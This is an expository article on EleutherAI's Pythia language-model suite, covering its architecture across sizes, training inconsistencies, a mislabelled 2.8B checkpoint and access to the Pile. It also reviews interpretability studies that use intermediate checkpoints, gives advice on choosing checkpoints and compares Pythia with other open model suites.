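The Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order only within each set of eight, although EleutherAI describes all 16 that way. At step 40,000, for example, the standard 70M model trained on the same batch as the standard 12B model, but not the same batch as the deduplicated 70M model. The deduplicated models also begin a second pass through their data at about step 98,700, so comparing the two sets at the final step mixes the effect of removing duplicates with the effect of repeating data. Biderman and colleagues also published benchmark scores from step 93,000, the last step they had measured before the second pass began.

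### What still changes with size

The eight sizes share a recipe, but a larger model is not simply a smaller one with more of everything.

| Model | Name before 2023 | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Vector width | Heads per layer | Width per head | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.00100 |
| 160M | 125M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 0.00060 |
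| 410M | 350M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.00030 |
| 1.0B | 800M | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 0.00030 |
| 1.4B | 1.3B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 0.00020 |
| 2.8B | 2.7B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.7B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 13B | 11.33 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 0.00012 |

Comparing sizes also requires deciding whether to count the embeddings. The two embedding matrices make up 73% of the parameters in the smallest model (70M) and about 4% in the largest (12B). The 12B model is 168 times as large as the 70M model by total parameters, but about 600 times as large without the embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses, although they named the models after the total because it determines how much memory a model needs.

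Depth does not always increase with model size. The 1.0B model is more than twice as large as the 410M model but has 16 layers instead of 24. With the parallel layout, the longest chain of components is one per layer, so it is shorter in the larger model. If an ability that needs many sequential steps gets worse between these two sizes, depth could be the reason. Layer 12 is halfway through the 410M model but three quarters of the way through the 1.0B model, so whether "larger models recall facts in later layers" is true of this pair can depend on whether the researcher counts layers or fractions of the depth. LAMBADA scores still rise with size despite the drop in depth, from 51.6% for 410M to 56.2% for 1.0B and 61.6% for 1.4B.

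The width of each attention head affects any claim that counts heads. A head with 256 dimensions can carry more information between tokens than one with 64, and might do work that several narrow heads share in another model. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 1.0B model has 128, so if the larger model uses fewer heads for some task, the reason may simply be that its heads are fewer and wider. Wider heads also have more rotated dimensions. Each head in the 410M model has 16, which form 8 pairs that rotate at different speeds, while each head in the 1.0B model has 32 pairs for representing the distance between tokens.

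The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Its peak is about eight times higher for the 70M model than for the 12B model, because larger models usually need smaller steps to train stably. All the runs raise the rate over the first 1,430 steps and then lower it gradually to a tenth of its peak. When a researcher finds that larger models learn something at an earlier step, the models being compared have read the same text by that step but have adjusted their weights at different rates. Using one rate for all sizes would not have solved this, because a rate that suits the 70M model could make the 12B model's training fail. Biderman and colleagues kept the batch size constant and followed common practice for the learning rate.

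Every model trains on 300 billion tokens, about 4,300 per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model. By the last checkpoint, the small model may have learned nearly all it can, while the large one might still improve with more text. A gap between them therefore reflects both their capacity and how close each is to the limit of what it can learn.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by choosing their pairs carefully, though no pair differs only in its number of layers. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, but the 1.4B model is twice as wide. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. The 6.9B and 12B models share a learning rate and a width per head. EleutherAI later added 14M and 31M models. The 31M model has the same learning rate, number of layers and number of heads as the 70M model, but is half as wide.

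The documentation for the 14M model is inconsistent. A later copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms lists it under the standard Pile, while EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* page describes a model trained only on the deduplicated version. Anyone extending a comparison to that size has to determine which version the model was trained on.

A difference between sizes could also be due to chance. EleutherAI trained one run per size with the same seed, 1234, but models of different shapes cannot start from the same weights. Biderman and colleagues considered several runs per size and estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. EleutherAI later trained nine more seeds for each size up to 410M. Each larger size has only one run, so nobody can separate the effect of size from chance in those models.

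EleutherAI trained every model except the 1.0B in the 16-bit number format fp16. With fp16, the 1.0B run's error jumped late in training and did not recover, so the team switched it to bf16, which covers a wider range of values with less precision. Using fp16 to run the finished models can also cause trouble. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) evaluated Pythia-1.4B in 32-bit precision because a first attempt in fp16 produced logits that were not finite numbers.

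### What uniformity cost

Pythia needed one batch size for all its models so that each would read the same text at each step. This went against accepted practice for small models. GPT-3's developers had used smaller batches for their smaller models, and the literature warned that large batches would keep small models from learning properly. Biderman and colleagues trained models under a billion parameters with batches four to eight times the usual size and found no such problem. The large batches also let them spread the 70M model over 32 GPUs instead of 4, which made its training about eight times faster.

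The other risk was the parallel layout, which Black and colleagues had reported hurts models below about 6 billion parameters. But Biderman and colleagues used it at every size, then compared the finished models with OPT models of matching shape. The scores below are percentages of correct answers with no solved examples in the prompt. In WinoGrande, the model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence, so guessing scores about 50%.

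| Pythia / OPT | LAMBADA, Pythia | LAMBADA, OPT | WinoGrande, Pythia | WinoGrande, OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 125M | 32.8 | 37.9 | 53.1 | 50.3 |
| 410M / 350M | 51.6 | 45.2 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| 1.4B / 1.3B | 61.6 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| 2.8B / 2.7B | 64.7 | 63.6 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| 6.9B / 6.7B | 67.3 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 65.3 |

Pythia performs about as well as OPT overall, and its small models are not consistently worse. This doesn't prove that the parallel layout is harmless at small sizes, because OPT was trained on different text with a different recipe, and better text could have made up for a loss from the layout. Testing this would require training a small Pythia model with attention and the MLP in sequence and everything else unchanged. Deduplicating the training data made little difference. The 12B model scored 70.5% on LAMBADA when trained on the standard Pile and 71.0% when trained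 on the deduplicated one.

Scores that were good in 2023 are modest now, and the smallest models are weak by any standard. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* page lists an MMLU score of 25.9%, about what guessing among the four options would give. A researcher can use the 70M model to study how a network completes a repeated phrase, but not to study factual recall when the model hasn't learned the facts.

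### Retrained, renamed and mislabelled versions

EleutherAI trained the suite twice. In the first version, now called v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large as the others, and the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the rest. The v0 models also lacked checkpoints before step 1,000. The team decided that a controlled suite should not have these inconsistencies and retrained every model, although the new models scored no differently on benchmarks. Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours, more than half of them for the 12B model. Training both versions of both sets took 544,280 GPU-hours.

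The new models replaced the old ones under the same names on 31 March 2023, and the old ones moved to names ending in "v0". A paper from before that date may describe different weights from the ones its model name now loads. The v0 step labels can also mislead, because EleutherAI relabelled the checkpoints of the three models trained with larger batches to match the number of tokens read. For example, "step1000" of the v0 1.4B model is really step 500.

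EleutherAI renamed the Pythia models in January 2023, when it began to count both embedding matrices in their sizes. The 70M model appears as "19M" in papers from 2022, and the 12B model as "13B". At the same time, the team found that a typo had made one model smaller than intended, and replaced that model.

A more serious problem is that the Pythia model labelled "2.8b-deduped" is probably mislabelled. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left the 2.8B size out of its analysis after finding a possible mismatch between the checkpoints and the order of the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) then tested for a statistical link between each Pythia model and the order of the text in particular training runs. The deduplicated 6.9B model matched the deduplicated order, as it should. The "2.8b-deduped" model showed no link to that order (p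 = 0.91) but did show one to the standard order (p ≈ $10^{-60}$), where p is the probability of a match at least this strong arising by chance.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* approached the question by repeating the start of training. Its author trained the 2.8B deduplicated model from step 0 on the standard Pile and, separately, on the deduplicated copy, then measured how far each result was from the published weights. The run on the standard Pile was closer in every direct comparison, with a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the best reproduction. The differences are small, but a control makes them more convincing. When the author did the same with the 70M deduplicated model, whose label is not in dispute, the run on the deduplicated copy was closer.

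The author also found that the files for the standard 2.8B model were corrupt. One set held the same weights at every step, and these were almost identical to the final weights of the "deduplicated" model. Another set held copies of the deduplicated model's checkpoints. A study that compared the two 2.8B models to measure the effect of duplicate training data could therefore have compared the deduplicated model with itself. According to the write-up, EleutherAI is repairing the files.

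None of these reruns reproduced the published weights exactly, even with the original software versions. The original run used 64 GPUs and the reruns used at most 16, so the same numbers were added in a different order, which slightly changes the rounded sum. These small differences grow with every step. After 1,000 steps, the rerun 70M model's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the published ones, where 1 means the same direction. Researchers who change some text and continue training from a checkpoint should compare the result with their own rerun on the unchanged text, because a rerun drifts from the published model even when the text is the same.

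### Can researchers still get the Pile?

Using Pythia's main advantage requires its training text, the Pile, and the original download is gone. It was hosted on a website called The Eye. Gizmodo reported that The Eye took down Books3, the largest collection of books in the Pile, after a legal notice from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group that had found about 150 of its members' titles there. The Hugging Face user monology reported in *No longer downloadable (and solution!)* that the rest of the Pile had also been removed, apparently to avoid copyright claims. EleutherAI's page for Pythia's 70M model still directs readers to the Pile's official website or a community mirror.

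EleutherAI's *pile* repository on Hugging Face is no substitute, because it contains a description and a loading script but no text. The script fetched its files from The Eye. Oumi (2025), which makes software for training models, marks the dataset as deprecated in its code.

Incomplete copies of the Pile remain easy to find. monology posted a version without Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, YouTube subtitles and OpenWebText2, the five of the Pile's 22 parts that its creators had not listed as explicitly permitted for AI training. According to Hyak's *The Pile*, the University of Washington's computing service installed a copy without the copyrighted material for its own users in September 2025. These copies are good enough for training a new model on similar text or sampling typical inputs. But researchers cannot use them to determine what text Pythia was trained on at a given step, and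 a count of how often a name occurs would miss every mention in the removed books and subtitles.

For that purpose researchers need the tokenised version that EleutherAI prepared for Pythia. The *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* repository stored it in 30 GB files, about 600 GB in all, and a separate repository held the deduplicated version. In March 2026, the *pile preshuffled seeds* instructions for EleutherAI's extra training runs still listed both repositories as the source of the text. Researchers can turn the tokens back into words with the public tokenizer, so these files contain the same books that led to the original's removal, and a similar complaint could get them taken down.

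EleutherAI has since released *The Common Pile v0.1*, a successor made of openly licensed text. Developers can train new models on it without the same copyright problem, but it cannot replace the Pile in a study of what Pythia learned and when.

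## What have intermediate checkpoints shown about how models learn?

Biderman and colleagues released Pythia with three case studies that relied on its intermediate checkpoints and the known order of its training data. Other groups have since used the checkpoints to find when particular attention heads appear, compare runs that differ only in their random seeds, and study whether separate model families acquire skills in the same order.

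### Pythia's case studies

To test whether the training text causes gender bias, Biderman and colleagues went back to about 10,000 steps before the end of training for the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models. They resumed training on the same text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. This covered the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens. For the 1.4B model, they also ran the experiment over the last 21%.

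Two benchmarks measured the effect of the swap. The WinoBias score is how often a model gives the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation the higher probability. The CrowS-Pairs score is how often it gives the more stereotyped of two sentences the higher probability. The swap lowered the WinoBias score at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Results on LAMBADA barely changed.

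Only the pronouns differed between the two versions of the text, so this is better evidence of a cause than comparing models trained on different collections. The size of the effect is less certain. Neither benchmark was designed for models that generate text, so the team had to adapt both, and the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training. The published models also served as the baseline, and later reruns of Pythia drifted from the published weights even on unchanged text, although drift alone would be unlikely to push four models in the same direction.

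The second study asked whether a model memorises text better if it reads that text late in training. Several members of the team expected so, because the model has less time afterwards to absorb the text into its general knowledge. They took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, prompted the model with the first 32, and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If order makes no difference, memorised sequences should turn up at a constant average rate, and the number $n$ in each batch of text should follow a Poisson distribution:

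$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of memorised sequences per batch. Biderman and colleagues counted these sequences in batches of 512 and found that the Poisson distribution fitted extremely well for the 12B models, with and without deduplication. A developer therefore cannot protect private text by placing it early or late in training. The team still suggests placing sensitive text at the beginning, so that the developer can check a partly trained model for memorisation before paying for the rest of the run. The fit rules out a large change in the rate over training, but it could miss a small one, because the counts would still be very close to Poisson. The team chose 32 tokens largely arbitrarily, because testing all reasonable lengths would have cost about as much as retraining the models.

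The third study returned to the link that Razeghi and colleagues had found between GPT-J's arithmetic performance and how often each number appears in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues could examine only the finished model, but Biderman and colleagues ran similar problems on the deduplicated suite at a series of checkpoints, and counted each number only in the text the model had been trained on by then. They did the same with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, counting how often the names in a question and its answer appeared together in one training sequence.

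After step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions involving terms that appeared more often in their training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this link, and smaller models mostly never did. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common 10% of numbers and the least common 10% kept widening as training continued. Biderman and colleagues call the link an emergent property of larger models. It may arise partly because frequency starts to matter once a model can do the task at all. Models below a billion parameters rarely answered correctly even with 16 solved examples in the prompt, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong cannot do much better on common terms.

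### When circuits appear

These case studies dated changes in what models answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, dated changes in the parts that produce the answers. They looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks, together with the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. They chose four tasks that small models can learn and that other researchers had already analysed:

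| Task | Prompt | Correct preference | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | Mary gives the drink |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | A woman's name |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or higher | The first year ends in 01 |
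| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | "The key" |

They measured behaviour in models up to 12B and searched for circuits in those from 70M to 2.8B. Patching every connection separately at every checkpoint would have been too slow, so they used a gradient-based method that estimates how much the output would change if one connection carried its activation from the altered prompt. The method scores all the connections in a fixed number of passes, whatever the model's size. They then kept the highest-scoring connections, replaced the activations on the rest with those from the altered prompt, and looked for the smallest set of kept connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Each search considered at most 5% of the connections.

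Models of different sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. All models above 160M parameters learned the greater-than task at about the same rate. On the indirect-object task, the 410M to 2.8B models learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like the 160M model's.

The heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar points. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In most of the models, they emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, and performance on the greater-than task rose immediately afterwards. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the indirect-object task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on that task.

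Individual heads sometimes changed roles. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that function towards the end of training as a head in layer 11 took it up. Task performance stayed steady throughout.

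Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in the finished 160M model to see whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads use this to turn the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name-movers then copy "Mary". Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name. The researchers measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each link at each checkpoint. Once the circuit had formed, the figures were stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The larger models used nearly the same steps but also used duplicate-token heads, which the 160M circuit lacked.

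Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations rest on at most six model sizes, so only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions, and that results from Pythia alone may not hold for other families. They had only one training run per size, so they could not tell whether another run would learn the task at the same point or solve it the same way.

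### Ten runs of the same recipe

EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addressed that problem for the small models by adding nine runs with new seeds at each of the 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M sizes. With the original runs, this makes ten seeds per size. The 45 new runs saved about 7,000 checkpoints. A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the text. It also changes which documents end up together in a sequence, because the software shuffles documents before joining them. A difference between two seeds can therefore come from the initial weights or from the text.

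Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, but two models can score the same while getting different questions right. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the answers themselves with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model picks each option. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If two models each spread their answers evenly over four options, the agreement expected by chance is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions.

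Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the seed 0 run of the same size and found that agreement (kappa) peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. They suggest that agreement peaks early because all the models first settle on the same wrong answers, then diverge as they begin to learn. So even when ten runs finish with similar scores, which questions a model answers correctly depends partly on its seed. A researcher who traces the mechanism behind one fact that a model gets right may be studying something that a model trained with another seed never learned.

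Two of the 50 runs went wrong, both at 410M, with seeds 3 and 4. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A model fitted to summary statistics of each checkpoint's weights sorted the checkpoints into five stages. Healthy runs passed through the stages in order, while the two outliers entered the third stage early and never reached the fourth in the usual way. The outliers departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell, but the method was of little use as a warning because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

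Researchers could not have learned any of this from a single run per size. If EleutherAI's only 410M run had been one of the two outliers, a researcher comparing sizes would have seen a weak 410M model and might have blamed its size.

The new runs are also relevant to the pronoun study. The models developed a strong preference for male words between steps 100 and 1,000, which the first dozen checkpoints capture. But bias scores varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs. Small differences between two models on those benchmarks are therefore hard to interpret.

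### Attention heads across seeds

Because the new runs read their text in different orders, they can show whether the timing that Tigges and colleagues found depended on one particular sequence of documents. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the token immediately before the current one. If $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to the token before it, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is:

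$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Trott computed this on ten English stories for nine seeds at each of four model sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, at 16 checkpoints. At every size the strongest such heads emerged around step 1,000, and a curve fitted to all the models together put the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. Training curves from two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, so the timing was almost independent of the order of the text. Curves from different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, with larger models starting slightly earlier, rising more steeply and reaching a higher peak.

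The position of the strongest head was much less regular. In the 14M model it appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and its layer varied more between model sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether the models rely on them.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means different things after "marinated" and after "friendly". For each checkpoint, they measured how well the distance between a word's vectors in two sentences predicted human judgements of how related its meanings were. Performance jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the 14M model was close to its final level by step 2,000. Two heads in its layer 3 learned to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Setting their query and key matrices to zero reduced performance far more than doing the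 same to two other heads in the layer. In the 410M model, the effect was about 30 times smaller, probably because its 384 heads overlap in what they do.

Across nine seeds of the 14M model, the changes again came at the same steps, and the key head was again in layer 3 for about half the seeds and in layer 4 for the rest. Removing one of the two heads hurt performance more early in training, and removing the other hurt it more later, much like the exchange of roles that Tigges and colleagues saw in the 160M model.

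Attention heads also vary from run to run in other models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-2-style models, with 50 runs for most designs and five for the largest. They ran the same prompts through each pair of runs and matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of the other. A head's stability is the average similarity of its best matches across all the other runs, where 1 means that every run has an identical head. In an 8-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were the least stable, and the drop in stability there was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts. Some middle-layer heads matched a head in a neighbouring layer of another run better than any head in the same layer, which fits the switch between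 layers 3 and 4 in Pythia.

The residual stream was much more stable across training runs than the heads were. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, also made heads more consistent. But in the deeper layers, unstable heads affected the model's output more than stable ones did, so researchers cannot safely ignore them. A finding such as "head 2 of layer 3 does this" may therefore apply to only one run. The evidence from Pythia better supports claims such as "a head in the middle layers starts doing this at about step 1,000".

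### The order of skills across model families

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared Pythia with models that other developers trained on different text: OLMo-2 at three sizes, OLMo-3 7B, and two 7B models from LLM360, a project that publishes its training checkpoints. They built 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. For each model, they ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%.

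Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. The lowest was 0.64, between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M. Copying emerged first, then changes of letter case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In three cases it emerged before both of them, and all three involved picking out a word's first letter.

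The agreement depends on how researchers define when a model has learned a task. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced a fixed threshold with a fraction of each model's own best score. A weak model can quickly reach half of a poor final score without being able to do the task. Some agreement is unsurprising, since any reasonable learner should be able to copy a word before it can translate and reverse one. The result extends the findings on Pythia to models trained on different mixtures of text, but it concerns only the order in which models learn tasks, and the number of tokens they needed for each task differed.

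The shape of a model's activations also changes in a similar sequence in Pythia and OLMo. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many directions a model uses to represent its inputs. Their measure is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of variation along direction $i$. It equals 1 if all variation lies along one direction and rises as the variation spreads over more. In both model families, it fell sharply while the learning rate was still ramping up, then rose, and later fell again. As it rose, the models' predictions came closer to the statistics of short phrases in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mainly during the final fall, which fits the late gains on that benchmark in Pythia's larger models.

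### When outputs lag behind activations

Most of these dates come from outputs, and a model's outputs pass through its unembedding matrix, which is also still learning. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, showed that this can make an ability look later than it is. If $h$ is the final residual stream vector and $w$ is a token's row in the matrix, the token's logit changes between two checkpoints by:

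$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

A rise in the correct answer's logit can therefore come from better activations, a better matrix, or both. To separate these causes, He and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from activations. In the 6.9B Pythia model at step 512, a probe classified the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly. The model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, and no intermediate version of the matrix did better than chance when applied to the same activations.

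In three Pythia sizes, the unembedding matrix reorganised most sharply between step 512 and about step 1,600. Most of the changes described above fall in or near that window. A head that Tigges and colleagues dated to about step 1,000 may have formed somewhat earlier, especially if its score depended on the unembedding matrix. The logit lens can also date changes too late when researchers use it to compare early checkpoints. Probes can date them too early, because they can find information that the model does not yet use.

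Swapping in a later matrix gives weaker evidence for the lag than the probe results do. On agreement prompts, using the final matrix raised the accuracy of the 1.0B model's step-1,000 activations from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to line up with the step-1,000 one. The gain therefore came largely from how the two matrices happened to be oriented.

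The timing of these changes may depend more on the training recipe than on the amount of text. All Pythia models share a batch size and a warm-up, the opening steps during which the learning rate rises, so at every model size step 1,000 comes after the same number of tokens and at the same point in the schedule. He et al. tried to separate the effects of token count and schedule by training four small models. Halving the warm-up did not change when the matrix developed. Raising the learning rate of the matrix alone made its features peak earlier, at step 32 instead of 64 for a fourfold increase, with little effect on the final loss. These were single runs of a 31M model on 10 billion tokens. They rule out the warm-up as a simple explanation for the matrix's timing in that model, but nobody has run the same test on induction heads.

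### Choosing which checkpoints to load

Most studies use a small selection of Pythia's checkpoints because the full set is so large. For the 12B model, 20 checkpoints take up about 474 GB, while all 154 take up 3.6 TB.

Researchers can save storage by deleting each checkpoint after using it, but the computation still grows with the number of checkpoints. For a single pair of eight-token prompts, patching the residual stream at every token and each of the model's 36 layers takes 288 runs per checkpoint. That comes to 44,352 runs over all 154 checkpoints, or 5,760 over 20.

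The choice of checkpoints matters more than the number. Rivière and Trott ran all 154 checkpoints only for the 14M model. For the other models they used 20 checkpoints, at step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and steps 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 143,000. The table compares these with 20 checkpoints spaced every 7,000 steps from 7,000 to 140,000.

| Change | When it happens | Even spacing | Rivière and Trott's list |
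|---|---|---|---|
| Heads attend to the previous token | Steps 512 to 2,000 | Over before the first checkpoint | Checkpoints at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Name-mover heads appear | About steps 1,000 to 4,000 | Over before the first checkpoint | Between 512 and 5,000 |
| Agreement between seeds peaks | About step 1,000 | Peak missing | Peak visible |
| Frequency starts to predict accuracy | After step 65,000 | Between 63,000 and 70,000 | Between 50,000 and 75,000 |

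If checkpoints were evenly spaced, the first would fall at step 7,000, after 14.7 billion tokens. Previous-token heads, induction heads and name-movers would all be present by then, so a researcher could not tell which came first. The order matters because an induction head relies on a previous-token head for its input. Agreement between seeds would also look nearly flat, without the peak near 0.7. The sampling used by Liu and colleagues has a similar limit. They took about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. That is enough to show that copying and translation emerge at different times, but skills that emerge within the first few thousand steps will often first appear at the same checkpoint.

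The early-heavy list instead covers later training too sparsely. Eleven of its 20 checkpoints fall in the first 512 steps, less than 0.4% of training, and only nine cover the rest. This leaves a gap of 25,000 steps around the point where frequency starts to matter. The list would also show only roughly when the 160M model's name-mover head loses its role, which happens around step 14,000.

A better plan for a study of circuits is to load checkpoints in two rounds. The first could use steps 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 7,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 30,000, 45,000, 60,000, 80,000, 100,000, 120,000 and 143,000. If a measurement changes between steps 60,000 and 80,000, the researcher then loads the checkpoint halfway between them and repeats the search in the half that contains the change. Narrowing the change down to 1,000 steps takes at most five more checkpoints, or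 about 118 GB for the 12B model. This works only when the measurement changes once. The first round would miss a head that gains a role and loses it again between two checkpoints, so a study of heads exchanging roles needs more closely spaced checkpoints throughout training.

The checkpoints that EleutherAI saved limit how precisely researchers can date these changes. It saved none between steps 512 and 1,000, a stretch of about a billion training tokens in which several of the changes begin. Dating a change within that stretch requires retraining the model with more frequent checkpoints, as was done for the 160M model, and few groups could afford that at 12B.

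## Which open model family suits which question today?

Pythia is the best suite for studying the start of training, but its models are weak by current standards and EleutherAI released no fine-tuned versions of them. Researchers studying more capable models, fine-tuning or other kinds of training text need a different suite.

The table compares the main model suites with intermediate checkpoints. Many of the details come from an October 2026 survey by He and colleagues, who needed models with enough checkpoints around step 1,000 to track the unembedding matrix. The newest entry is Olmicro, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also the maker of OLMo, released on 30 November 2026.

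| Suite | Sizes | Number and spacing of checkpoints | Earliest after step 0 | Training text | Fine-tuning stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 154 per model, dense at the start, then every 1,000 steps | Step 1 | The Pile, as tokens | None |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 7B: at least 5 before step 1,000, then every 1,000 steps or closer up to step 9,000 | 7B: step 150 | Public | Every stage |
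| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 7B: none between steps 0 and 1,000 | 7B: step 1,000 | Public | Every stage, in three branches |
| LLM360 Amber and Crystal | 7B each | Amber: 360, numbered in order. Crystal: separate sets for each training phase | Not labelled by step (Amber) | Public | Chat versions only |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | About 118, every 40,000 steps | Step 40,000 | Public | Some |
| BLOOM | 560M to 7.1B | 8 per model, mostly 50,000 or 100,000 steps apart | Step 1,000 | On application | Final version only |
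| Cerebras-GPT | 111M to 13B | Early schedule undocumented | Undocumented | The Pile | None |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | None before step 5,000 | Step 5,000 | Public | Chat version only |
| Olmicro | 275M to 2.7B | 1,707 over five sizes, mostly every 1,000 steps | Step 1,000 | Public | None |

### Early training

He et al. made Pythia their main suite because it has checkpoints starting from the first training step, after only 2 million tokens, and because all its sizes share one tokenizer and data order.

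They explained why they didn't choose each alternative. OLMo 3 7B has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, and the original OLMo 7B has fewer before step 1,000 than OLMo 2. TinyLlama's checkpoints start too late, and SmolLM3's are too far apart. Cerebras-GPT has no documented schedule for its early steps, and some of its versions need special loading code. Amber's labels give a checkpoint's position in the series but not its training step. Crystal also needs special loading code, and it was trained on a mix of text and computer code.

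The gaps between checkpoints are large compared with the changes researchers want to date. In Pythia, induction and name-mover heads emerge within the first 8 billion tokens. TinyLlama's first checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's after about 94 billion, nearly a third of the length of Pythia's training run. If these models develop at all like Pythia, both kinds of head are already in place by their first checkpoints.

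Some changes happen too early in training to study even with OLMo 2's checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured when models start to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia the preference began to grow by about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 48. The study could not date its start in OLMo 3, which has no public checkpoints from that period. OLMo 2 7B's first checkpoint, after roughly 600 million tokens, would also have been too late.

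Most of these objections concern only the start of training. SmolLM3's evenly spaced checkpoints are good enough for studying slow changes over trillions of tokens.

### More capable models with a training history

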